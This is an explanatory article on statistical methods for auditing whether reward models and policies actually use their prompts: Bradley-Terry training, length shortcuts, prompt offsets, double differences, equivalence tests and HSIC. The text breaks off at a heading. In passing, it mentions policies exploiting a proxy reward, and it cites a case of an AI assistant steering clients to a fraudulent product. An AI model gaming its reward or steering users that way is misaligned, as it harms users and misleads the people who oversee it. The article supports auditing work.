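# Statistical tests for whether learned reward functions depend on the right context

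## Reward models, policies and the idea of independence

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is meant to be higher for better responses. Developers of large language models use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can fairly easily say which of two answers they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

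The language model in that last step is a policy, a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are "heater on" and "heater off", and one possible policy turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. For a robot, the state might be a spoken instruction and a camera image, and the action might be an arm movement.

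The context is the part of the input that the task requires the model to take into account. This is the prompt for a reward model, and the instruction or some observation that matters to the task for a policy. A reward model that gives a recipe the same high score whatever the user asked for ignores its context, and so does a thermostat that runs on a clock instead of the temperature. If the nights are reliably cold and the days mild, the clock thermostat may do very well all winter. Its records would show the heater on when the room was cold, just as the records of a thermostat that responds to temperature would.

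### Training on pairs of responses

The usual training data are triples: a prompt $x$, a response $y_c$ that an annotator chose, and a response $y_r$ to the same prompt that the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that the first response wins:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

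Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average over the dataset of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The quantity in the brackets is the reward gap, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the gap is 0, the model gives the chosen response a 50% probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). If the gap is 3 in favor of the chosen response, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. If it is 3 in favor of the rejected response, the loss is 3.05. Developers typically build the reward function by adding a small linear layer to a language model to convert its final internal state into one number.

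*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same constant to both scores changes neither their difference nor the loss, so individual scores have no absolute meaning, and training does not determine any prompt offset (a term that depends only on the prompt).

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also describes generative reward models, which write a critique, and models that compare two responses directly without scoring each one. Scalar reward models are the natural choice for statistical tests because they give one number for each prompt and response.

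### What the scores are for

The most direct use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which the language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model. In rejection sampling, developers fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring responses.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores as the training signal itself. The policy $\pi$ writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer changes the policy so as to increase

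$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include this term because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and without the penalty the policy will tend to find responses that score well without being what people want.

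Most of these uses compare responses to the same prompt, but some compare responses to different prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Picking the five highest-scoring responses overall, rather than the best response to each prompt, selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. This relies on score differences between prompts, which the training loss never constrained.

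### How the loss can fall while the prompt goes unread

Suppose the training set holds two comparisons. For the prompt "Which planet is the largest?", the annotator preferred "Jupiter" to "Mars", and for "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", the annotator preferred "Shakespeare" to "Marlowe". A function can learn which answers were preferred without learning anything about the questions. If it scores "Jupiter" and "Shakespeare" 3 and "Mars" and "Marlowe" 0 under every prompt, its loss is 0.05 on each comparison.

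In a third comparison, the prompt is "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" and "Mars" is preferred to "Jupiter". A function of the response alone gives these two answers the same gap in reward as in the first comparison, but the correct gap is now the opposite one. It minimizes its total loss on the two planet questions with a gap of zero, which gives a loss of 0.69 on each. A function has to use the prompt to do better.

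Preference datasets contain few comparisons like the third one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the space of possible responses is so much larger than any dataset that different samples typically contain different pairs. The loss falls as long as the gap within each pair grows, which can happen even if the model ignores the prompts completely. Collecting more responses per prompt doesn't change this. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, annotators ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs, all belonging to the same prompt.

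A real reward model doesn't need to memorize names, because it can often rely on broad features of the response instead. In the standard illustration, from *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), 80% of the winning responses in a dataset are the longer ones, so a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens (the word fragments that language models process). This shortcut also lowers the average loss on such data, from 0.69 for a model that has learned nothing to 0.50 for one that always scores the longer response about 1.4 higher. Testing on held-out pairs from the same source wouldn't expose the shortcut, because the longer response wins 80% of the time there too.

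Liu and colleagues trace the problem to how people assemble the data. Both responses in a pair are on topic for their own prompt, so the data never shows the model how to score a good answer to the wrong question. They distinguish a contextual signal, which is how well a response serves the prompt, from context-free artifacts such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. If signal and artifact are perfectly correlated in the training data, no analysis of that data can show whether the artifact influenced the annotators' choices. Researchers are still working on separating the two. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), for example, adds a training signal based on how well one can predict the prompt from the response.

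Some qualities of a response, such as clear grammar, are good under nearly any prompt, and a reward model isn't malfunctioning when it rewards them. The worry is a model whose scores depend only on such qualities.

### Independence and conditional independence

"The score ignores the prompt" is an informal statement, and probability theory offers more than one way to make it precise. Two variables $A$ and $B$ are independent if knowing one tells nothing about the other. In symbols, $P(A,B) = P(A)\,P(B)$ for every combination of values. They are conditionally independent given a third variable $C$ if the same holds within each value of $C$:

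$$P(A,B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C)$$

In other words, once $C$ is known, $A$ provides no further information about $B$. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) states the definition in this form for continuous variables, with probability densities in place of probabilities.

Take an invented reward model that never reads its prompt and mostly scores length. Half the prompts ask for recipes and half are trivia questions. Recipes tend to get long responses (80% of the time) and trivia questions short ones (also 80%). A long response gets a high score 90% of the time and a short one 10% of the time, because a few other features of the response, unrelated to the prompt, matter a little. The probabilities of the eight combinations are:

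| Prompt | Response | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Long | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Recipe | Short | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trivia | Long | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Trivia | Short | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Half of all scores are high and half of all prompts ask for recipes, so if prompt and score were independent, a recipe with a high score would have probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37, so 74% of responses to recipe prompts score high, against 26% for trivia. By construction, the model does not use the prompt, so prompt and score are dependent only because both are related to response length.

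Prompt and score are dependent overall but conditionally independent given length. Among long responses, the share of high scores is 0.36/0.40 = 90% for recipes and 0.09/0.10 = 90% for trivia. Among short responses, it is 10% for both.

The opposite pattern is also possible. Suppose half the prompts ask for a long answer and half for a short one, and the responses are long or short at random with equal probability. A reward model that gives a high score exactly when the length matches the request depends on the prompt as much as a model can. Yet half the scores are high under each kind of prompt, so prompt and score are independent. They are dependent only conditional on length, because the prompt then determines the score. Neither marginal nor conditional independence implies the other, so an auditor has to decide which one corresponds to the failure of interest.

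### Tests, errors and effect sizes

An auditor has only a finite sample, not the table of probabilities. In a finite sample, two independent variables will nearly always look slightly related by chance. A statistical test is a rule for deciding whether the apparent relation is too strong to be explained by chance. It starts from a null hypothesis, such as "prompt type and score are independent", which is a claim about the process behind the data. The test may reject this claim.

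A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which here means reporting a dependence that does not exist. The level of a test is the rate of Type I errors that the auditor decides in advance to tolerate, conventionally 5%. A null hypothesis usually covers many possible distributions, and Shah and Peters count a test as valid only if its Type I error rate is at or below the level for all of them. Power is the probability that the test detects a dependence that does exist, so a test that never rejects has no power, even though it makes no Type I errors.

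Most tests report a p-value. The American Statistical Association defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed (reprinted in CrossFit's *The ASA Statement on P-Values*, 2020). When that model is the null hypothesis, a small p-value means that data this extreme would be rare if the null were true. It isn't the probability that the null is true. The auditor rejects the null when the p-value is at or below the chosen level.

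An effect size measures how strong a relation is, which a p-value does not. Suppose an auditor finds high scores for 30 of 50 recipe responses and 20 of 50 trivia responses. The difference is 20 percentage points, and the usual large-sample test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.046. Another auditor, with 5,000 responses of each type, finds 2,550 and 2,450 high scores. The p-value is again about 0.046, but the difference is only 2 percentage points, which may be too small to matter. The confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, is roughly 1 to 39 points for the first auditor and 0 to 4 for the second. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies on how people read such results, reports that readers make fewer mistakes with estimates and intervals than with significance tests alone,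 though many still overstate how certain an interval is.

Power also depends on sample size. If the true rates of high scores are 60% and 40%, the first auditor's test detects the difference only about half the time with 50 responses of each type, but about 98% of the time with 200 of each. This is important in audits for ignored context because the null hypothesis there is often that the fault exists. An auditor who fails to reject "the score does not depend on the prompt" has failed to show that the reward model works, just as a drug trial that fails to reject its null has failed to show that the drug works. The reward model may ignore the prompt, or the auditor may have had too little data to detect the dependence.

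### Recorded data and query access

How much an auditor can learn also depends on their access to the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that investigations of AI incidents should be organized around access. Their running example is a financial firm's AI assistant that begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The company that made the model can inspect its weights and training data, the firm has logs and prompts, and an outside regulator has only inputs, outputs and other external evidence. These three levels of access can support different conclusions about the same incident.

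For questions of independence, the distinction between recorded data and query access matters more. An auditor with recorded data has a fixed list of inputs and scores (or inputs and actions) that somebody else collected, while an auditor with query access can choose inputs to submit and see the outputs. The common term "black-box access" doesn't separate the two cleanly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for saved transcripts as well as active probing, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves it for the ability to query a system and analyze the outputs, and lists logs under a separate heading.

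In a log of the invented length-scoring model's scores, recipes score far higher than trivia answers because they are longer. An auditor who didn't account for length would conclude that the model responds to the prompt. The log includes each response only under its own prompt, so it doesn't show what the same response would have scored under another. An auditor with query access can replace a long recipe's prompt with a trivia question, score the recipe again and find that its score hasn't changed.

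Query access also has difficulties. The auditor has to choose which inputs to try, and some may be unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a recipe offered in answer to a trivia question. Access may depend on the developer's permission, and a provider can update a model without notice, so today's queries may go to a different model from the one that produced last month's log. Recorded data, by contrast, show how the model behaved on the inputs it received.

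Can tests of independence and conditional independence, on recorded data or with query access, reveal that a reward model or a policy does not use the context its task depends on? And what can an auditor justifiably conclude about the model when such a test finds a dependence, or fails to find one?

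## Theory: which hypothesis about context to test

The most direct way to state that a reward model ignores its prompt is as a conditional independence: given the response, the prompt carries no further information about the score. This hypothesis has odd properties for a scalar reward model because the score is a deterministic function of the prompt and the response, with no measurement noise.

Let $S = r(X,Y)$ be the score of a randomly drawn prompt $X$ and response $Y$. The null hypothesis, that $S$ and $X$ are conditionally independent given $Y$, holds exactly when the reward function ignores the prompt almost everywhere on the data, meaning for all combinations of prompt and response except a set with probability zero. For a fixed response $y$, the score under prompt $x$ is always $r(x,y)$. Conditional independence requires the score to have the same distribution under every prompt that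 occurs with $y$, so all of these prompts must give the same score, $h(y)$. Conversely, if $r(x,y) = h(y)$, the score depends only on the response, so the prompt adds no information.

An auditor with query access can refute this hypothesis with two queries. If one response gets different scores under two prompts that could both occur with it, the null is false, and the auditor needs no p-value. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) argue in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* that the null of conditional independence is always false for neural networks, because the output is a function of every input and any change to an input alters it numerically. Very small differences can also come from the hardware. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, recomputed the scores of three reward models on another type of GPU at higher numerical precision, the new scores correlated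 with the old ones at slightly below 1 (0.9996 or above). For a policy that samples its actions, the argument applies to the action probabilities, because a single different action may be due to chance.

Recorded data create the opposite problem, because in most preference datasets each response appears under only one prompt and therefore identifies it. On such data, every reward model's score is a function of the response alone, even if the model uses the prompt perfectly, so the null is trivially true. Robot data have the same defect when the camera image identifies the instruction. The auditor can avoid this by conditioning on a summary of the response, such as its length, but that changes the hypothesis. A model that ignores the prompt and rewards bullet points will then seem to depend on the prompt if recipes have more bullet points than trivia answers of the same length.

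The exact null is too weak a target because, with query access, it is false for practically every neural network, and rejecting it shows only that some prompt changes some score. Burns and colleagues propose a null based on replacement instead. They compute a statistic of the output for the real input, replace the feature of interest with $K$ random draws, and count how many of the new outputs give a statistic at least as large. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by $K+1$. For example, if a response scores higher with its own prompt than with any of 99 replacement prompts, the p-value is 0.01. This test is closer to what an auditor wants to know because it compares the real prompt with alternatives. When applied to raw scores, though, it can still detect an effect that doesn't change any preference.

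### Three models and two responses

Suppose three reward models each score two responses to a prompt, giving 5 to the first response, which is better, and 3 to the second. An auditor then rescores both responses under a different prompt, for which the second response is better.

| Model | Scores under own prompt | Scores under second prompt | Reward gap, own prompt | Reward gap, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
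| A | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 and 3 | 1 and -1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 2 | -2 |

Model A's scores are the same under both prompts. Model B's scores both fall by 4, so they depend on the prompt, but its reward gap does not. Only model C's preference changes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A and B give the first response an 88% chance of winning with either prompt, while C's probability drops from 88% to 12%. If a training set contained the second prompt with the correct label, A and B would each have a loss of 2.13 on that comparison, and C would have a loss of 0.13.

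A test on raw scores would rank these models incorrectly. The average absolute change in score is 4 for B and 2 for C, so B appears to depend more on its prompt than C does, even though B makes the same mistake as A with the same confidence.

### Prompt offsets

B differs from A only by a prompt offset: it subtracts 4 from every response under the second prompt. That such an offset has no effect on preferences is easy to prove. Let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt and define $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For any two responses to the same prompt,

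$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so it is the same for $r$ and $r'$ on every comparison. For the same reason, $r$ and $r'$ give the same ranking of responses within each prompt and the same best-of-N choices. Conversely, if two reward functions give the same Bradley-Terry probability for every pair of responses to every prompt, their score differences must be equal, because $\sigma$ is one-to-one. Then $r'(x,y) - r(x,y)$ is the same for all responses $y$ to $x$, so it is a prompt offset.

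Even in reinforcement learning, adding $c(x)$ to the reward does not change the optimal policy. It adds the average of $c(x)$ over prompts to the objective, and the policy cannot affect that average because it determines only the responses.

A reward model of the form $h(y) + c(x)$ has the same preferences between responses for every prompt. The score of any fixed response still varies with $c(x)$, and a powerful enough test on raw scores will detect this. Neither the detection nor the size of the effect shows whether the prompt changes the model's preferences. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that the share of score variance lying between prompts can take any value from 0 up to (but not including) 1, depending on the choice of $c$, while the loss and all the rankings stay the same. This matters in practice because the average scores of released reward models differ a good deal from prompt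 to prompt.

However, training a reward model by regression on absolute ratings does not leave the offset free, because the loss penalizes an offset that moves scores away from the ratings. An offset does matter when a developer pools responses to many prompts, as in Lambert's example of picking the five highest scores overall.

### The double difference

A statistic that avoids the problem compares the reward gap under two prompts. For prompts $x$ and $x'$ and responses $y$ and $y'$, define

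$$D = r(x,y) - r(x',y) - r(x,y') + r(x',y')$$

Any reward function can be written as $r(x,y) = b(y) + c(x) + g(x,y)$, where $g$ is the part that a sum of a response term and a prompt term cannot express. In $D$, each of $b(y)$, $b(y')$, $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the four $g$ terms remain. $D$ is 0 for models A and B above and 4 for model C.

If the double difference $D$ is zero for all prompts and responses, then fixing one reference prompt $x_0$ and one reference response $y_0$ gives $r(x,y) = r(x_0,y) + r(x,y_0) - r(x_0,y_0)$, which is a function of the response plus a function of the prompt. So the precise way to say that the prompt never affects the reward gap is that $D$ is always zero.

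Statisticians call $D$ an interaction contrast, and *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) relates it to a decomposition of the total variance. If prompts and responses are drawn independently, half the mean squared change in score when the prompt changes equals all the variance that involves the prompt, including offsets, and a quarter of the variance of $D$ equals the part due to the interaction of prompt and response. In the example, with the two prompts and two responses each equally likely, model B's score has a variance of 5, of which the prompt offset contributes 4, the response 1 and the interaction 0. Model C's score has a variance of 1.25, of which the offset contributes 0.25 and the interaction 1. The interaction therefore accounts for 80% of C's variance and none of B's.

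The double difference $D$ can miss a reward model's dependence on the prompt, depending on which responses the auditor compares. For example, an auditor might take two good recipes for lentil soup and replace their prompt with a trivia question. A reward model that penalizes off-topic responses might lower both scores by 10, which leaves $D$ at zero even though both scores depend on the prompt. If $y'$ is instead a good answer to the trivia question, the same model will lower the recipe's score and raise the answer's, and $D$ will be large.

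Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a harmful case of the same kind. They argue that a reward model built on a language model can hardly learn an offset that depends on the prompt alone, and tends to learn one that also depends on what the responses to that prompt have in common, such as the format of an academic paper. This term cancels within the training pairs, as a true offset would, because both responses share the format. It stops canceling when a policy writes in the wrong format. For a prompt asking for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, their standard reward model scored a technology article (-3.01) above an actual advertisement (-3.15). After they corrected for the bias, the advertisement scored higher. An auditor who tested only response pairs from the training data would have mistaken the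 bias for a harmless offset.

The scale of rewards is a further difficulty. Mao and colleagues give an example in which one response scores 1,000,000 against 0 under 0.1% of prompts and 0 against 1 under all the others. Its average score is 1,000 against 0.999, even though the other response wins under 99.9% of prompts. Averaging reward gaps would mislead in the same way. Mao and colleagues therefore average the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. In their example the first response wins with an average probability of about 27%, which describes the model's preferences much better. An auditor can apply the same conversion to double differences by computing the win probability of $y$ over $y'$ under each prompt and taking the change.

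### Equivalence tests and tolerances

The double difference defines what to measure, but an exact null of zero is no more plausible for $D$ than it was for raw scores. *Detecting practically significant dependencies in infinite dimensional data via distance correlations* (Dette and Kroll, 2024) cites John Tukey's remark that the effects of two treatments always differ "in some decimal place", and argues that perfect independence is just as rare. An auditor with enough queries will reject the exact null for nearly any model. Failing to reject it also doesn't show that the model ignores its prompt, since the auditor may have had too little data.

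Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, examine a machine-learning example of this. An earlier experiment trained image models by two methods, with two training runs each, and the methods' average accuracy scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) were within 0.006 of each other. But the experiment had only about a 3% chance of demonstrating that the methods were within 0.01 of each other. It would have needed about 12 runs per method for an 80% chance, even if the two methods were truly identical.

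An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the other side. The auditor chooses a tolerance $\delta$ before seeing the data, and the null hypothesis becomes that the effect $\Delta$ is at least that large:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta$$

Rejecting this null is positive evidence that the effect is small. The standard procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one against $\Delta \le -\delta$ and one against $\Delta \ge \delta$, and conclude equivalence only if both reject. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the interval along with the tolerance, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on $\delta$.

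For a prompt audit, the average absolute change in win probability is a better measure of effect than the signed average of $D$, in which increases for some pairs can cancel decreases for others. The absolute change cannot be negative, so only the upper limit matters. Suppose an auditor decides that a model practically ignores the prompt if the average change is below 5 percentage points, then tests 400 response pairs and finds an average change of 3 points with a standard deviation of 8. The standard error is 0.4 points and the 95% upper confidence limit is about 3.7, so the auditor can conclude that the effect is below the tolerance. With 25 pairs and the same average and standard deviation, the limit is about 5.7, so the auditor cannot draw that conclusion. A test of the exact null would have rejected in both cases, since a single change that clearly exceeds rounding error is enough to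 reject it.

Showing the opposite, that a model uses its prompt to a meaningful degree, also requires a tolerance. The auditor tests the null hypothesis that the effect is at most $\delta$ and rejects it if the lower confidence limit is above 5 points. If the interval contains 5, neither conclusion is justified. The average effect can be small even when the effect on a minority of prompts is large, so a careful auditor would set a second tolerance for the share of pairs whose preference reverses.

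Dette and Kroll develop both kinds of test for distance correlation, a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1. Their method is more complicated than an ordinary permutation test because shuffling the data simulates exact independence, while these tests compare the data with a dependence of size $\delta$. In their simulations, showing that a dependence is below the threshold takes larger samples.

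Choosing the tolerance takes judgment, and the literature offers only partial guidance. *Testing for practically significant dependencies in high dimensions via bootstrapping maxima* (2022) suggests basing it on how much dependence the later analysis can tolerate. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares two kinds of probe for reading a language model's internal state, sets its margin of 0.03 at twice an empirical tolerance of 0.015. For a reward model, paraphrases provide a natural scale. Rewording a prompt should not change preferences, so any change it does cause is a baseline for judging the change that a different prompt causes.

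The sample also has to match the claim. More prompts and responses make an estimate for one trained reward model more precise, but they provide little evidence about whether the training method usually produces models that ignore prompts. As Knopov and Shvai show, a larger test set doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, and only more runs can reduce the uncertainty this variation causes.

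### Which prompts to substitute

Every quantity so far depends on how the auditor chooses $x'$. The auditor could draw any prompt from the dataset, or only prompts for which the response would be plausible. The number of plausible prompts depends on the response, since "About 20 minutes" could answer thousands of questions while a recipe for lentil soup fits few.

The case against unrestricted replacement is that it creates inputs unlike anything the model has seen. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives examples from tabular data, where shuffling a column can produce retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that such inputs force a model to extrapolate into regions with little or no data, and that the resulting importance measures overstate the role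 of correlated features. Burns and colleagues likewise want replacements to stay within the range of real inputs. If a soup recipe's score changes a lot when we replace its prompt with "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", we may learn little about how the reward model treats two reasonable answers to a cooking question.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend unrestricted replacement. In their example, a function returns its first input and ignores its second, but the two inputs are always equal in the data. They consider methods that measure an input's relevance by holding it fixed and averaging the output over the other inputs. If a method draws the other inputs from values that normally accompany the fixed one, the ignored input gets a nonzero relevance because its value reveals the value of the first input. Drawing the other inputs without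 that restriction correctly gives the ignored input zero relevance. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) similarly concludes that unrestricted replacement is preferable when the aim is to explain the model itself.

This objection is weaker for prompt substitution. The error arises when the auditor fixes the prompt and redraws the response. If the auditor instead fixes the response and redraws the prompt, a reward function that ignores the prompt gives the same score under any replacement, plausible or not, so neither unrestricted nor plausible replacement can produce a false alarm. However, unrestricted replacement may detect a sensitivity that only appears on absurd inputs. Plausible replacement may miss a real dependence on the prompt when the response is long and specific, because the original prompt may be the only plausible one.

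Mao and colleagues run into this second difficulty. They sample prompts from the dataset and weight each by the probability that a language model would have written both responses to it. Where they cannot compute that probability, they give the original prompt a fixed weight $p$ and divide the rest equally among the others. At $p = 1$ no other prompt counts, and the method attributes the entire reward gap to the responses, however closely the model reads the prompt. The weight is thus an assumption that can decide the result. (The conditional randomization test, which *SHAP-XRT* (2022) uses to explain predictions, also draws its replacements given the other inputs.)

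Between the two extremes, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replace prompts with random prompts, random prompts of similar length, the most similar prompts in the dataset, related prompts that ask for something else, and paraphrases. Reporting results for several of these is more informative than choosing one. If only random prompts change the reward gap, the model may be recognizing little more than the topic. Similar prompts with different correct answers are the most useful for an auditor who cares about choices between competent answers, because both responses remain plausible and the preference should change.

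### Three claims about context

"The reward model uses its prompt" can mean three things, and each needs its own test. The last three columns give the verdict for the example models.

| Claim | What to test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score depends on the prompt at all | Change in one response's score under a new prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| The dependence changes preferences | Double difference, and whether the reward gap changes sign | No | No | Yes |
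| The dependence follows the task-relevant part of the prompt | Whether the gap moves in the right direction when only that part changes | No | No | Unknown |

A nonzero double difference doesn't guarantee that the preference reverses. A model that scores the two responses 4 and 3 under the second prompt has a double difference of 1 and still prefers the first response, though that response's win probability falls from 88% under the first prompt to 73% under the second. This drop affects training but doesn't change which response is chosen in a best-of-two choice.

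Whether the third claim holds for model C is still open, because the two prompts may differ in many ways. C's preference moved in the right direction, but perhaps only because the second prompt was longer. To find out, the auditor has to edit the part of the prompt that determines the right answer and keep the rest as similar as possible. The auditor also has to make edits that should not matter and check that they don't affect C's preference.

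Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built a benchmark close to this design. Each item has two similar prompts with different correct responses, such as a question about the primary colors in subtractive color models and the same question about additive ones. Response consistency is how often the reward model scores a prompt's correct response above the other prompt's response. Instruction consistency is how often it scores a response higher under its own prompt than under the other. Averaged over four datasets, reward models with 7 billion parameters scored 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, where guessing gives 50%. Three of the researchers, judging 100 items by majority vote, scored about 82% on both.

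Response consistency deserves more weight than instruction consistency. It compares scores within a prompt, so any offset shared by all of that prompt's scores cancels. Instruction consistency compares scores across prompts, and a large offset can push it to 50% even for a model with perfect preferences. Suppose the correct response always scores 2 points above the incorrect one, but every response gets an extra 10 points under the first prompt. Both responses then score higher under the first prompt, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Shen and colleagues expected the lower result on instruction consistency because the training loss ranks responses and not prompts. Such a loss leaves each prompt's offset unconstrained, which is one specific way it can lower instruction consistency.

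The 53.6% is therefore the more informative figure. It is close to the 50% that a model would get if it ignored its prompt, because such a model prefers the same response under both prompts and is right under exactly one of them. But a model that distinguishes questions about color from questions about cooking, and cannot tell "additive" from "subtractive", would do no better. To distinguish these two models, the auditor would have to repeat the within-prompt comparison, using the correct response to an unrelated prompt as the alternative. The model that ignores its prompt would stay at 50%, while the one that recognizes the topic would score well above it.

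## Theory: dependence measures and permutation tests

Comparing the reward gap under two prompts requires query access. An auditor with only a log can check only whether prompts and scores vary together. The ordinary correlation coefficient isn't suitable because it requires numbers, whereas prompts are text, and it detects only linear relations. The dependence measures below compare pairs of rows instead. If scores depend on prompts, two rows with similar prompts will tend to have similar scores.

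### Kernels

A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a function that measures the similarity of two objects. It must equal the inner product of their feature vectors, $k(x,x') = \langle \phi(x), \phi(x') \rangle$, for some map $\phi$ from objects to vectors. These vectors may have infinitely many entries, but nobody needs to compute them, since the methods use only the kernel values.

For categories such as "recipe" and "trivia", the simplest kernel is 1 for two objects of the same category and 0 otherwise. For vectors of numbers, the most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

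$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how close two vectors must be to count as similar. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, vectors at distance $\sigma$ have 0.37, and vectors at distance $2\sigma$ have 0.02. Some kernels work on text directly. *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues) used a kernel that compares two texts by the ten-character strings they share.

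### HSIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether similarity in one variable goes with similarity in the other. For $n$ rows with contexts $x_i$ and scores $y_i$, the calculation has three steps:

1. Compute two $n \times n$ similarity matrices, $K_{ij} = k(x_i,x_j)$ for the contexts and $L_{ij} = l(y_i,y_j)$ for the scores.
2. Center each matrix by subtracting from every entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding the overall mean. This corrects for rows that are similar to everything.
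3. Multiply the entries in matching positions of the centered matrices $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and average the products.

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

In a four-row example, the contexts are 0, 0, 1, 1 (two trivia questions and two recipes), the scores are 0, 0, 1, 1 (two low and two high), and both variables use the same-or-different kernel. Every row of each similarity matrix has two ones and two zeros, so all the means are ½. Centering turns the ones into ½ and the zeros into −½. The two matrices are identical, so every product of matching entries is ¼ and HSIC is ¼. If the scores are 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, the positive and negative products cancel and HSIC is 0.

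The sample formula estimates a property of the process behind the data:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')\,l(Y,Y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]\,\mathbb{E}[l(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_{X'}[k(X,X')]\;\mathbb{E}_{Y'}[l(Y,Y')]\big]$$

Here $(X',Y')$ is a second, independent draw from the same process. The expression is the squared distance between two average feature vectors. One is the average for actual pairs of context and score, and the other is the average for pairs whose context and score come from separate draws. With the same-or-different kernel, the expression becomes the squared difference between $P(A,B)$ and $P(A)\,P(B)$, summed over all combinations of categories $A$ and $B$.

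HSIC registers every kind of dependence only if its kernels are characteristic. A kernel is characteristic if any two different probability distributions have different average feature vectors. The linear kernel, which multiplies two numbers, is not characteristic, because its only feature is the number itself and two different distributions can have the same mean. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and so is the same-or-different kernel, whose average feature vector is the list of category probabilities. *HIDE and Seek* (2025), which applies HSIC to the internal states of language models to detect hallucinations, uses the Gaussian kernel for this reason.

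With characteristic kernels for both variables, the population value of HSIC is zero if and only if the variables are independent. Gretton (2015) shows in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* that a characteristic kernel for only one variable is not enough to guarantee this equivalence. His counterexample has points spread evenly around a circle, with a linear kernel for the vertical coordinate. At any horizontal position, a point is equally likely to be above or below the center, so the average vertical coordinate is always zero. HSIC is therefore zero, even though the horizontal coordinate determines the vertical one up to its sign. A linear kernel would also miss the dependence in a reward model whose gaps are large in both directions for recipes and small for trivia.

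### Distance covariance

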